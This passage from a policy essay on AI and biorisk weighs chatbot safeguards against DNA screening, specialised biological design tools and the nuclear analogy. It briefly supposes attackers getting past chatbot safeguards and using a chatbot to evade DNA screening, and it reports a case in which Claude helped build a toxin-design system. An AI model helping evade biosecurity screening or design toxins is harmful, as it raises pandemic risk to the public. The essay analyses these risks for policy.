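Either barrier alone would let through 10% of people. Adding the second cuts the danger by a factor of ten only if the barriers are independent, and they may not be. If nearly all of the 10% who get past the chatbot's safeguards are skilled enough to get past screening too, the share that gets past both approaches 10%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. The table below assumes that some attackers are skilled enough to beat both barriers every time. The others' chance of beating each barrier is set so that each one stops 90% of all attackers.

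| Attackers who always beat both barriers | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| none | 1% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% |

Even a few highly skilled people make the two barriers together much weaker than multiplying the chances of getting past each would suggest. A novice with no laboratory would struggle with both, while a biologist at a respected institute could pass OpenAI's vetting and a DNA supplier's customer check for much the same reasons. Someone who got past the first barrier could also use the chatbot to help them avoid DNA screening, which gives developers a good reason to be especially strict about that subject.

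A weak barrier can still be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor call safeguards in models "brittle" but accept that they can slow down casual attackers. If DNA screening stops 90% of attempts and a chatbot's safeguards independently stop only 30%, the share that gets through falls from 10% to 7%. That reduction is worth some inconvenience to biologists when the threat is a pandemic, but it wouldn't justify refusing to discuss biology.

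The case for putting all the effort into defences at later steps would be stronger if they already worked. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better DNA screening, closer tracking of dangerous materials and expert tests for gaps, but they admit that governments' record on such measures has been "underwhelming". An AI developer can change its own model within a month, whereas fixing DNA screening requires other organisations to act.

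In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan object most to governments restricting what companies may release when no one has yet shown harm. But they regard voluntary testing by developers before release as a fairly mild step that could give defenders time to prepare.

### Specialised biological tools

Most biologists who design molecules with AI use specialised tools, not just chatbots. These tools learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and they predict how a molecule will behave or propose a new one. In 2023 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that chatbots could let more people cause harm that experts can already cause, while design tools could let experts cause worse harm than anyone can now.

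There is some evidence that the tools are becoming powerful. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used a DNA model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. These viruses can't infect people, and the model's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. Designing a dangerous human virus would probably be much harder, partly because nobody could easily test hundreds of attempts.

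*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Aidan Peppin and colleagues, reviewed research on chatbots and specialised tools and found much of it speculative or methodologically weak. It found no immediate danger from either, but chatbots and tools have both improved a lot since then.

For now, chatbots are probably the greater risk when the user is an amateur, and design tools when the user is a well-equipped expert. An amateur wouldn't know what to ask a protein model for or how to make what it proposed. But the two risks are becoming harder to separate, because a chatbot can write the code to run a design tool and explain the output. In one case Anthropic reported in September, Claude helped scientists build a system for designing new toxins.

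Looking only at consumer products therefore misses part of the danger. Many specialised tools come from universities, have few users and are free to download. They fall well below SB 53's computing threshold, and the federal rule that set a lower threshold for biological models is no longer in force. DNA screening has an advantage because anyone who wants to use a design has to turn it into physical material, whichever model produced it.

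### Is AI like nuclear technology?

People often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and the comparison is apt in a few ways. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that both technologies have peaceful and violent uses and matter to rival great powers. Both also depend on physical inputs that few countries can make, which for AI means advanced chips.

Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear technology matter more than the similarities. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can look for a fairly clear line between peaceful and military work. AI models have no such line, since a model that helps design a drug could also help design a poison. The makers also differ. By their count, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two.

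The chips are also less like uranium than they seem. Every new bomb needs more fissile material. A developer needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with the weights can copy it for almost nothing and run it on far fewer chips. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that restricting AI models could delay the spread of their abilities by a few months at most. Their estimate is among the more pessimistic, but even a year is short compared with the decades by which controls on nuclear material have delayed the spread of nuclear weapons.

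Amodei compares today's models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which governments test because a bad one can kill many people. He thinks a comparison with "weaponizable nuclear materials" may fit later models.

The nuclear precedent arguably supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than it supports restricting chatbots, because nonproliferation has succeeded mostly by guarding uranium and plutonium. The nearest equivalent in biology is synthetic DNA, which is much harder to guard. Many companies sell it, thousands of ordinary laboratories need it every week, and laboratories can make their own with a benchtop machine.
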